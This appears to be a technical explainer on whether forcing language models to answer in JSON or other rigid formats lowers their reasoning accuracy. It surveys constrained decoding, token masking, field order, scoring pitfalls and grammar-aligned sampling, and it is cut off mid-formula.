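# The Cost in Reasoning Accuracy of Forcing Language Models into Rigid Output Formats

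## How is a language model made to answer in a fixed format?

Structured output is text that a language model produces in a form other software can read directly. The most common form is JSON, which stores data as named fields with values, such as `{"answer": 460}`. Programs that use a language model to query a database or fill in a record need structured output because code written to read a number from a field named `answer` usually cannot use a paragraph of prose. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, or they can force it by restricting what the model can write. Since 2024, several research groups have measured whether imposing a format makes models worse at mathematics, logic and other tasks that take several steps of reasoning. They disagree about the size of the loss and its cause. Much of the disagreement depends on how models generate text and on which method each study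 used to impose the format.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, often tens of thousands long. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, set out the basic loop. The model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the draw produces a token that marks the end. (Under greedy decoding the software takes the most probable token each time instead of drawing at random.)

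So whatever the model has already written is part of the input for whatever it writes next. This matters a great deal for problems with several steps. Take a word problem that Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, use as their illustration. Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of her week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and this week she worked 45 hours. How much did she earn? A free-form answer, meaning ordinary text with no demand on its structure, might run:

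> The first 40 hours bring in 40 × $10 = $400. Overtime pays 1.2 × $10 = $12 an hour, so the other 5 hours bring in $60. Her earnings are $460.

By the time the model reaches the total, the numbers 400 and 60 are already in its input, and only one addition remains. Researchers call intermediate reasoning of this sort a chain of thought. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, the probability of a final answer $Y$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$ is

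$$P(Y \mid x, R) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reasoning written before the answer, and $s_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens that precede $s_t$. Change $R$, or leave it out, and every factor in the product can change.

Here is the same answer as JSON with two fields:

```
{"reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400. Overtime rate 1.2 × 10 = 12. 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460.", "answer": 460}
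```

And here it is with one:

```
{"answer": 460}
```

A program can read either version, but they are very different tasks for the model. The two-field version leaves room for the chain of thought, though the model has to write it inside a quoted string. In the one-field version, the model must produce 460 straight after the word `answer` and a colon, without first writing any intermediate results. The order of the fields matters for the same reason. If `answer` comes before `reasoning`, the model commits to a number before it writes the reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect that number.

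### From a polite request to a hard constraint

The least restrictive method is two-pass generation, in which a first call answers the question in ordinary text and a second call rewrites that answer as JSON. Tam and colleagues call this "NL-to-Format" (NL stands for natural language). The first call doesn't mention JSON, so the format cannot interfere with the reasoning, though the second call can still make copying errors. According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), this method roughly doubles token consumption.

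A format-requesting prompt asks for the format in the original question ("give your output as JSON with the fields `reasoning` and `answer`"), but nothing forces the model to comply. How well this works depends heavily on how complicated the format is. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on thousands of real JSON schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the fields and value types that a JSON answer must contain. With two worked examples in the prompt and no enforcement, the model produced valid output for 90% of a set of function-call schemas and 13% of a set whose schemas had between 100 and 500 fields.

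JSON mode, a setting that several commercial providers offer, ensures that the output is valid JSON, apart from edge cases such as an answer cut off in the middle. It does not ensure that the output has the right fields, or has them in a useful order. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, the prompt must still ask for JSON explicitly, since otherwise the model may emit blank space until it hits its length limit. Blank space is legal in JSON, so a check for valid JSON never stops it. The guide recommends the stricter option wherever a model supports it.

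That stricter option is constrained decoding with a schema or grammar, in which the software blocks every token that would break the required form. OpenAI introduced it as a commercial feature in August 2024 and describes the mechanism in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The software first converts the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. At each step, it uses those rules to determine which tokens may come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the schema calls for an object with one numeric field named `value`, an opening brace is allowed as the first token but not after `{"val`. OpenAI also trained its model to follow schemas. On the company's own test of complex schemas, the model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added.

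The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so the number in the `answer` field can still be wrong, as OpenAI warns. A refusal or a length limit can also leave the output incomplete. How reliably the output fits the schema also depends on the software. On the schemas with 100 to 500 fields, Geng and colleagues got valid output 41% of the time from Guidance, the best of the open-source constrained-decoding packages on most of their datasets. Another package, Outlines, gave valid output 3% of the time, largely because it timed out. Studies of reasoning avoid most of this trouble by using very small schemas, usually with just a reasoning field and an answer field. OpenAI's service also writes the fields in the order in which the schema lists them, so a developer can make the reasoning come first by listing it first.

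The constraint can apply to just part of the output. In a mode switch, the model generates freely until a trigger token or delimiter appears, and then the software starts blocking tokens.

### A single masking step

Engineers call the blocking step a mask. Suppose the model is answering the Eliza problem under a schema that requires `answer` to be an integer, and it has just written `"answer":`. This example uses invented figures and, to keep the arithmetic short, gives only four tokens any probability of coming next.

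| Next token | Before the mask | Allowed? | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `460` | 0.45 | yes | 0.75 |
| `$` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `450` | 0.15 | yes | 0.25 |
| `"` | 0.10 | no | 0 |

An integer cannot begin with a dollar sign or a quotation mark, which would begin a string, so the software sets the probabilities of both to zero. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The software divides each by 0.60 so that they sum to one, then draws the next token from the result.

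Nguyen and colleagues write the general rule as

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s' \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s' \mid x, R, s_{<t}).$$

$V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of tokens that the constraint $C$ allows after the tokens already written. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens before masking, 0.60 in the example. If the model already gives all its probability to allowed tokens, $Z_t$ is 1 and the mask has no effect.

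In this one step, the mask doesn't improve the model's arithmetic. The right answer is still three times as likely as the wrong one. Over a whole output, however, many such steps can distort the model's choices, because each token the software allows becomes part of the input for the next step.

The set of allowed tokens changes as the text grows. Willard and Louf show this with a toy vocabulary of five strings, `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`, and a pattern that accepts decimal numbers. At the start, the software blocks only `A`. If the model then writes `.2`, the software must also block `.` and `.2`, because a number cannot have two decimal points. Checking every token in a real vocabulary at every step would be slow, so they compute in advance which tokens are allowed in each state of the pattern, then look them up during generation.

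### Measuring the loss

The format cost is a model's accuracy on a task when it answers in free text minus its accuracy on the same task when it answers in the required format. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems in free text and 74% in JSON, the format cost is 6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues call this quantity the "format tax".

A model's measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. Strict accuracy is the share of outputs that are both correct and readable by the specified parser. Lenient accuracy is the share that contain the correct answer in any form. If the software expects JSON and the model correctly replies in plain prose that Eliza earned $460, the reply counts only towards lenient accuracy. The gap between the two measures can be very large. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing tokens, reports that Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% on a set of school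 mathematics problems when the scorer required an exact answer template, and 75% when it did not.

Lenient accuracy is also hard to measure. A common shortcut is to take the last number in the output as the answer, but *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that this number may be an intermediate result or something unrelated. In *vSkipper* (2026), the model checkpoint under test tended to add a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the last-number rule took 95 as the answer. The base model often failed the strict rule because it left out the required marker or put a dollar sign after it. The checkpoint scored 5.53 points below the base model under the last-number rule and 5.31 points above it under the strict rule, and neither difference is a good measure of mathematical ability.

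Some studies avoid these rules by having a second language model extract the answer, as Tam and colleagues do. Lee and colleagues try the parser first and fall back on pattern matching if it fails, to measure reasoning separately from compliance with the format. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if the parser cannot extract it. Both approaches are defensible, but under Nguyen and colleagues' scoring, constrained decoding gets credit for every correct answer it makes readable, even where the reasoning has not improved. Comparisons of these studies' results should account for this difference.

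A fair comparison therefore has to use the same scoring, the same task description, and the same worked examples, or none, in both conditions. The description matters because models are sensitive to small changes of wording, which is why Tam and colleagues average over nine combinations of prompts. Most importantly, both conditions have to leave equal room for reasoning. Comparing the free-text answer about Eliza with `{"answer": 460}` cannot separate the effect of losing the chain of thought from the effect of losing free text. A researcher can measure how requesting a format affects accuracy by adding only that request to the prompt, and how blocking tokens affects it by keeping the whole prompt, request included, and switching only the mask on or off.

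Five sets of problems recur in these studies. The Eliza problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems about everyday situations. In Last Letter Concatenation, the model joins the last letters of a series of words, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "nrdn". MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and researchers often use its 198-question "Diamond" subset. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which attributes belong to which person or thing.

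### Where reinforcement learning comes in

The methods so far act on a finished model, but a model can also learn a format during training. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model produces many complete outputs, or rollouts, for each training problem. The verifier, which is a program or another model, determines which rollouts earn reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like those more probable. For the Eliza problem, the verifier has to find 460 somewhere in the rollout and compare it with the reference answer, so the difficulties of scoring apply here too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a canonical final answer, which is a short answer in the one form that the verifier accepts. The model can reason in any form before writing `\boxed{460}`. The verifier treats an attempt with a missing or malformed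 box as unparseable and does not search the text for a likely number. Otherwise, a mathematics library compares the contents of the box with the reference, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. Some training set-ups add a format reward, which depends only on the form of the output. Even without one, a strict verifier encourages the format to some extent, since a rollout that works out 460 correctly but omits the box earns no more than one that gets the sum wrong.

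## What did the first experiments find, and were the comparisons fair?

The dispute began in August 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that language models reason markedly worse when they have to answer in JSON, XML or YAML (the last two also represent named fields and values), and that stricter formats generally do more harm. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and later added GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced all six, but the experiments still matter because much of the later argument concerns their design, and several of the largest accuracy losses they found have causes other than the format itself.

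### The original experiment

The models answered under four conditions: free text, two-pass generation, a prompt requesting a format, and JSON mode. The formatted answers had just two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Three tasks required several steps of reasoning: GSM8K, Last Letter Concatenation, and Shuffled Objects, in which the model must track who holds what as people swap items in pairs. Four others were classification tasks, such as choosing a patient's diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. Pairing three descriptions of each task with three of each format gave nine prompt combinations.

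The GSM8K experiments also compared two prompts that requested a format without enforcing it. One asked only for JSON, and the other also specified the fields.

| Model | Free-form answer (%) | JSON requested, no schema (%) | JSON requested, with schema (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.33 | 89.66 | 89.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.51 | 86.99 | 23.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.99 | 74.70 | 49.25 |
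| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.13 | 64.67 | 48.90 |

Gemini lost essentially no accuracy when the prompt asked for JSON, whether or not it also specified the fields. Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for JSON, but scored 63 and 27 points below their free-text results when it also specified the fields. LLaMA lost 10 points when asked for JSON and another 16 when the fields were specified.

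Tam and colleagues conclude that overly restrictive schemas may hinder reasoning, but a schema with two fields is hardly restrictive when one is an open space for reasoning. With the same two fields in YAML, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 73.85%, only two points below its free-text score. Scores also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Claude's JSON scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points without a schema and 22.9 points with one, so the mean of 23.44% is a poor measure of JSON's general effect on Claude.

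GPT-3.5 Turbo may simply have reasoned less in JSON. According to the paper's cost figures, its GSM8K output was about a quarter cheaper in JSON than in free text. Developers pay by the token, so the JSON output was shorter, even though JSON adds brackets and field names. The paper doesn't explore this possibility.

Format requirements sometimes raised accuracy. Gemini scored 65.4% on Last Letter in free text and 77.0% when the prompt asked for JSON. On the diagnosis task, it scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors when the task is to pick one. They claim harm only for reasoning tasks.

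Their later results for GPT-4o-mini fit less well with the claim that stricter formats do more harm. On GSM8K the model scored 94.57% in free text, 87.17% with a format request, 86.95% in JSON mode and 91.71% under constrained decoding with a schema. Constrained decoding was the strictest method, but it beat both looser JSON methods on all three reasoning tasks. On Last Letter it also beat free text, by 86.07% to 83.11%.

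### Answers that came before the reasoning

Some of the worst scores come from the Last Letter task in JSON mode, where GPT-3.5 Turbo got 1.78% right, against 56.7% in free text. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the model named the four letters without working them out first. The low score therefore reflects the loss of the chain of thought, which would lower accuracy in any format. A fair comparison would have put the answer first in free text as well.

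Dylan Castillo, a developer, measured the effect of field order by itself in *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (2024). Castillo gave GPT-4o reasoning questions from LiveBench, a public benchmark, with two schemas that differed only in whether `reasoning` or `answer` came first. Over three runs, the model got 46.67% right with the reasoning first and 33.33% with the answer first. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (35% to 58%, and 23% to 45%). But Castillo used the same questions for both schemas, and a test that compares the results question by question gives a p-value below 0.01, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the order made no difference.

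Software can also reverse the order of the fields without the developer's knowledge. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), Castillo traced double-digit losses on all three reasoning tasks to Google's Python library, which sorted schema fields alphabetically, putting `answer` before `reasoning`. In a test of 100 randomly generated schemas, every output listed its fields alphabetically. Castillo then renamed the answer field `solution`, which sorts after `reasoning`, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.03% on GSM8K and 81.33% on Last Letter under an enforced schema. Tam and colleagues had reported 47.78% and 0.67% for the same model in JSON mode. Castillo had also improved the prompts, so the renaming may not explain the whole difference. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the service now keeps the schema's field order for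 Gemini 2.5 models.

### Broken JSON and lenient marking

Parsing errors at least partly explain Claude's fall to 23.44% on GSM8K. Tam and colleagues report them in 60.07% of its JSON replies on that task. They seem to have counted these replies as wrong, since scores rose when they had a model repair them. If so, Claude could not have scored above 40% however well it reasoned.

If the error rates and the scores come from the same runs, dividing each score by the share of readable replies gives a rough correction for broken syntax. Claude's score of 23.44%, with 39.93% of replies readable, rises to about 59%, still well below its 86.51% in free text. Broken syntax therefore explains more than half of the fall but perhaps not all of it, though Claude may also have broken the syntax more often on problems it would have solved. For LLaMA, with 22.75% of replies unreadable, the correction raises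 the JSON score from 48.90% to about 63% and narrows the gap with free text from 26 points to 12.

The authors are right, though, that broken syntax can't be the main cause everywhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced unreadable JSON on only 0.13% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy still fell by 27 points. LLaMA produced unreadable JSON on 0.15% of Last Letter problems, and its accuracy fell from 70.1% in free text to 28.0% in JSON.

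Free-form answers were easier to mark correct, because Claude 3 Haiku read each one and picked out the answer however the model had phrased it. On free-form GSM8K answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% when the answer was extracted by searching for the words "The final answer is" and a number, but 75.5% when Haiku extracted it. Gemma-2-9B gained much less, going from 82.5% to 86.0%.

The authors checked the extractor only indirectly. People read 300 replies and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on the final answer 97.7% of the time. The authors then chose Haiku as the extractor because, among the cheaper models they compared, it agreed best with GPT-4 Turbo, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The bigger problem is that free-form and JSON replies were marked differently. The free-form scores are close to lenient accuracy, while the scores for requested JSON are closer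 to strict accuracy, so part of the reported loss of accuracy comes from the marking.

### The reply from .txt

Will Kurt responded to Tam and colleagues in *Say What You Mean*, writing for .txt, which sells structured generation and so has a commercial interest in the result. He could examine their experiment in detail because they had released 12 gigabytes of recorded data.

Kurt first tested the extractor by scoring one recorded set of LLaMA's free-form answers to Last Letter in three ways. Accuracy was 0.35 with a strict search pattern, 0.57 with Haiku as the extractor, and 0.61 with a few looser patterns. The strict pattern had missed answers such as "e-S-S-E", where the model put hyphens between the letters. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after reading the failures, so their small lead over Haiku proves little. Still, the choice of extractor changed the score by up to 26 points, which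 is about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo lost on GSM8K when it had to follow the schema.

Kurt's more serious complaint was about the prompts. The free-form prompt spelled out the answer's layout. In JSON mode, a recorded Last Letter prompt for LLaMA told the model only that it "must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, naming a tool or showing a schema. LLaMA averaged 7.56% in that mode. Kurt blames the prompt, arguing that even a well-informed person could not have worked out what to write.

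Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the two JSON fields in order and included a solved example with four names, like the questions themselves. (The example in the original prompt had only two.) He then ran LLaMA-3-8B with and without constrained decoding:

| Task | Without constrained decoding | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last Letter | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0.41 | 0.44 |

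These results are strong evidence against the original JSON-mode score, because a model that gets 77% under constrained decoding with a clear prompt can still reason under the constraint. Kurt also concludes that structured generation improves performance, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a four-point gain is only six questions.

Kurt's baseline was also a problem. Castillo points out in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) that on GSM8K and Last Letter, both of Kurt's conditions used JSON examples and asked for JSON. The "unstructured" runs differed only in leaving out the mask that blocks tokens. Kurt therefore measured how blocking tokens affects accuracy when the prompt already asks for the format, but not how asking for the format affects it. Later studies develop this distinction.

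Tam and colleagues appear to have replied on the paper's discussion page, with a different objection to the baseline. LLaMA had scored 57.33% in free text with the solved example that Kurt discussed, but 78.00% with the same template and no example, one point above Kurt's best structured score. Across all nine prompts, it averaged 44.64% with an example and 70.07% without. The free-form accuracy of one small model on one easy puzzle can therefore range from 45% to 78% depending on the prompt, which makes a difference of a few points between formats hard to interpret.

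### Better prompts on other models

Castillo reran the comparison for LLaMA-3-8B with a proper free-form condition, in which the model reasoned in plain text and then wrote its result after the word "ANSWER". Each condition included three solved examples in its own format. On GSM8K, LLaMA scored 79.98% in free text and 79.45% under an enforced schema; on Last Letter, 74.00% and 78.00%; and on Shuffled Objects, 42.68% and 43.90%. Kurt's finding of no loss therefore held for this model against a fairer baseline.

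The result did not fully carry over to GPT-4o-mini. The table shows Castillo's scores beside the averages Tam and colleagues reported for their original prompts.

| Task | Prompt | Free-form answer (%) | JSON mode (%) | Schema enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Original | 94.57 | 86.95 | 91.71 |
| GSM8K | Revised, no examples | 94.31 | 93.33 | 93.48 |
| GSM8K | Revised, three examples | 93.86 | 93.25 | 92.95 |
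| Last Letter | Original | 83.11 | 76.00 | 86.07 |
| Last Letter | Revised, no examples | 87.33 | 90.00 | 87.33 |
| Last Letter | Revised, three examples | 92.00 | 90.00 | 93.33 |
| Shuffled Objects | Original | 82.85 | 76.43 | 81.77 |
| Shuffled Objects | Revised, no examples | 95.12 | 81.71 | 89.84 |
| Shuffled Objects | Revised, three examples | 92.68 | 62.60 | 65.85 |

On GSM8K the revised prompts nearly closed the gap, and on Last Letter neither method had a consistent advantage. On Shuffled Objects the revised prompts raised both scores but helped free text more, so free text's lead over the enforced schema grew from 1 point to 5. With three examples, the lead reached 27 points. Castillo adjusted the prompts further but could not close the gap.

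The comparison has two flaws. The free-form parser accepted answers with stray commas and full stops, and Castillo allowed up to three retries when a reply could not be parsed. The retries mostly affected a function-calling condition that the table leaves out, and no replies failed to parse in the JSON conditions on Shuffled Objects. Neither flaw seems large enough to produce gaps of this size.

Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a similar pattern once the fields were in the right order. In Castillo's runs without examples, enforcing the schema lowered accuracy by less than a point on GSM8K (93.71% to 93.03%) and by 11 points on Shuffled Objects (97.15% to 86.18%). Putting the schema in the prompt instead gave 92.28% on Shuffled Objects. With three examples, the prompt-based version scored 98.37%, free text 92.68%, and the enforced schema 84.96%. The mask may not be the only cause of the difference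 between the two JSON methods, because the enforced version passed the schema through a setting and left it out of the prompt, which also changed the model's instructions.

### A larger study that found almost no effect

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express (2025) used a formal statistical test to study the effect of output format. They report that the format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

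They used eight datasets, including GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects, and asked for JSON, XML or YAML in the prompt without enforcing the format. The structured and unstructured prompts both asked for reasoning followed by an answer, which removed the mismatch Kurt had criticised. They also varied the instruction, asking the model to approach each problem as a subject expert, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist, to check whether an effect of the format depended on one wording.

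For each pair of conditions they used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where the two disagree. Let $b$ be the number of questions the model gets right in free text and wrong in JSON, and $c$ the number it gets wrong in free text and right in JSON. If the format has no effect, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. The usual test statistic is

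$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a large value counts as evidence of an effect. Yuan and colleagues ran the test separately under each of the five instructions and pooled the results. They ran a similar test for the effect of the instruction, then sorted each case into one of five causal diagrams, according to whether the format, the instruction, both or neither had changed accuracy. ("Both" has two versions, which differ in a further statistical association between the two factors.)

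The design supports causal conclusions. The researchers changed only the format request in each prompt, so a reliable difference in accuracy must come from that request. However, "no causal effect" here means only that a difference did not reach statistical significance, which does not rule out an effect.

The headline count also needs some unpacking. Eight datasets and three formats make 24 comparisons. Yuan and colleagues classified each one twice, at significance thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, to get 48. The five exceptions come from just three comparisons:

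- On Shuffled Objects, JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% (p = 0.030).
- On code compilation, where the model predicts whether a program will compile, YAML lowered it from 83.1% to 79.1% (p = 0.051).
- On Last Letter, YAML raised it from 94.0% to 97.7% (p = 0.039).

Two of the 24 tests gave p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. These data therefore provide very little evidence that a required format generally lowers GPT-4o's accuracy when the prompt requests the format and the model reasons first.

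These results can't rule out small losses in accuracy. GSM8K, Shuffled Objects and the code task had only 200 questions each. If JSON made five correct answers wrong and corrected none, accuracy would fall by 2.5 points. But if format had no effect, the chance of five disagreements all going the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, which misses the 0.05 threshold for significance. Pooling over five instructions helps, though less than five times as many questions would, because the same questions recur. On a set of 40 questions about running computer networks, even a rise from 25% in free text to 33% in JSON was not significant. GPT-4o was also near its ceiling on several tasks, which leaves little room to see a difference in either direction.

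The same work shows that the result for GPT-4o does not hold for every model. On Shuffled Objects, the later GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% in JSON and to 93.4% in YAML, and both losses were highly significant. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 100% in all three formats and 98.8% without one.

Among the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 83.6% to 58.6% on GSM8K when answering in JSON. Yuan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions where the model had produced valid output every time, which roughly separates reasoning errors from syntax errors. Llama still fell from 84.1% to 60.3%, so broken JSON was not the reason. Broken JSON was largely the reason for Phi-3.5-mini's 17-point loss (87.9% to 71.1%), which shrank to 3 points on the questions with valid output, although those may also have been the easier ones.

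While preparing the data, the researchers also found wrong reference answers for five of the 150 Last Letter questions, mostly because the answer key treated double names such as "Juan Pablo" as one word. The scores in Kurt's two conditions differed by six questions on that test.

### How much of the original claim survived

The first experiments do not support the broad claim that rigid output formats reduce reasoning accuracy. Field order and weak prompts explain much of the loss in JSON mode, and unreadable output explains much of Claude's sharp drop on GSM8K. The GPT-4o-mini results that Tam and colleagues added contradict the claim that stricter formats do more harm.

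The narrower claim that JSON lowers accuracy on Shuffled Objects has better support. In tests designed to avoid the earlier mistakes, four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) lost between 3 and 30 points on this task when they answered in JSON, although one way of asking Gemini for JSON raised its accuracy. Kurt's opposite claim, that structure improves reasoning, rests on small differences in one model.

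Results for small models on GSM8K differ, and the reason is unclear. LLaMA-3-8B lost no accuracy when Castillo gave it three solved examples and enforced the schema. Its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, lost about 24 points even among valid outputs when Yuan and colleagues gave it no solved examples and only requested the format. The older model may have learned from the examples how to reason inside a JSON field, enforcing the schema may have helped, or the two models may simply differ. None of the experiments varied these factors one at a time.

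## How can blocking tokens change the answer?

At each step, constrained-decoding software allows a token if at least one valid output can still follow it, however unlikely the model is to write that output. So the model can choose a permitted token that it would normally follow with invalid text. The software then blocks that text, and the model has to continue with something it would rarely have written.

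### Masking and conditioning

Suppose developers ran a model freely many times, threw away every output that broke the format, and kept the rest. The remaining outputs would follow the model's own distribution, conditioned on the output being valid. For a complete output $y$ and a set $L$ of valid outputs, that distribution is

$$P(y \mid x, L) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in L]}{\sum_{y' \in L} P(y' \mid x)}.$$

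The denominator is the total probability of all valid outputs, so it is the same for every $y$. If one valid answer was twice as probable as another before conditioning, it still is afterwards.

To sample from this distribution one token at a time, the software would have to reweight each token by what is likely to follow it:

$$P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, L) = P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\frac{c(s_{\le t})}{c(s_{<t})}.$$

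Here $c(s_{\le t})$ is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, will produce a valid output. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the expected future grammaticality. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

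Masking replaces $c(s_{\le t})$ with 1 if any valid completion exists and with 0 if none does. Multiplying the masked steps together gives

$$P_C(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in L]}{\prod_t Z_t},$$

where $Z_t$ is again the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$. This divisor depends on the path that $y$ takes, so two valid answers that were equally likely before masking can have very different probabilities afterwards.

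In an invented two-step example, the first token is `a` with probability 0.9 or `b` with probability 0.1. After `a`, the model writes a valid but wrong answer 10% of the time and a correct answer in prose, which the parser rejects, 90% of the time. After `b`, it writes a valid and correct answer 90% of the time and a correct but malformed one 10% of the time.

| Complete output | Correct? | Valid? | Unconstrained | Masked | Conditioned |
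|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a`, then a valid answer | no | yes | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| `a`, then prose | yes | no | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| `b`, then a valid answer | yes | yes | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| `b`, then a malformed answer | yes | no | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Without any constraint, the model's strict accuracy is 0.09 and its lenient accuracy is 0.91. The mask allows both `a` and `b` as first tokens, since a valid output can follow either, so the model still starts with `a` 90% of the time. After `a`, the mask blocks the prose and leaves only the wrong answer, so accuracy with masking is 0.10. Under true conditioning it is 0.50, because the two valid outputs each had a probability of 0.09 before the constraint. Masking instead divides the wrong output's probability by 0.1, giving 0.90, and the correct output's by 0.9, giving 0.10.

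Even perfect conditioning falls far short of the lenient score of 0.91, because most of the model's correct answers were in prose and no method that samples only valid outputs can recover them.

Masking can also be more accurate than conditioning. If the valid answer after `a` were correct and the one after `b` were wrong, masking would score 0.90 and conditioning would still score 0.50. Masking distorts the distribution towards valid outputs that begin with high-probability tokens, whether those outputs are right or wrong.

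Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct by asking it for a binary string that ends in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. They then masked tokens to enforce a grammar that accepts only `00000` and five-digit strings starting with 1, and the share fell to 30%. A first digit of 0 was legal and about as likely as 1, but the only valid string starting with 0 was `00000`. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an idealised version of the calculation. A model that assigns equal probability to the grammar's 17 valid strings should produce `00000` one time in 17, but under masking it does so half the time.

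This grammar is an extreme case, designed to trap the model, and the prompt did not mention it. In a typical JSON answer with a clear prompt, the model already gives most of the required tokens a high probability, so the mask distorts the output much less.

### Trying to sample from the conditioned distribution

Calculating $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, and there are far too many to list. Rejection sampling is exact without needing $c$. The software generates freely and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This works well if the model usually follows the format, but otherwise it can take a great many attempts. When Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the SQLite database, only two of 500 free samples satisfied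 the grammar.

Park and colleagues call sampling from the conditioned distribution grammar-aligned decoding. They propose a method, ASAp, that learns $c$ from its own past samples. It starts as ordinary masking, with $c$ set to 1 for every prefix that could still become valid. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask blocked at each step and lowers its estimates of $c$ accordingly.

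In the invented example, suppose the first sample begins with `a`. The mask blocks 90% of the probability after `a`, so ASAp lowers its estimate of $c$ there to 0.1. It has not sampled `b` yet, so that estimate stays at 1. On the next sample, the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for `a` and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for `b`, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to about 53%. Once ASAp has also sampled `b`, both weights are 0.09 and the chance is exactly 50%.

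Park and colleagues prove that these estimates always converge to the true values, but they can converge very slowly. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B with each method on each of 36 problems, most of which required writing a short program. On the programming problems overall, ASAp came closer than masking to the conditioned distribution, but the two methods solved almost the same problems. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of the 2,000 samples, and masking did so in only 12. On another, where masking happened to favour the most likely output, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363.

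*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can be slow because it has to encounter each error before correcting for it, and long outputs can go wrong in exponentially many ways. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the conditioned distribution than samples from plain masking.

Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with one sample and repeatedly proposes replacements. The software takes a valid output, keeps a randomly chosen opening part, and generates the rest again under the mask. It accepts the new output $y'$ in place of the old one $y$ with probability

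$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid y')}{P(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$

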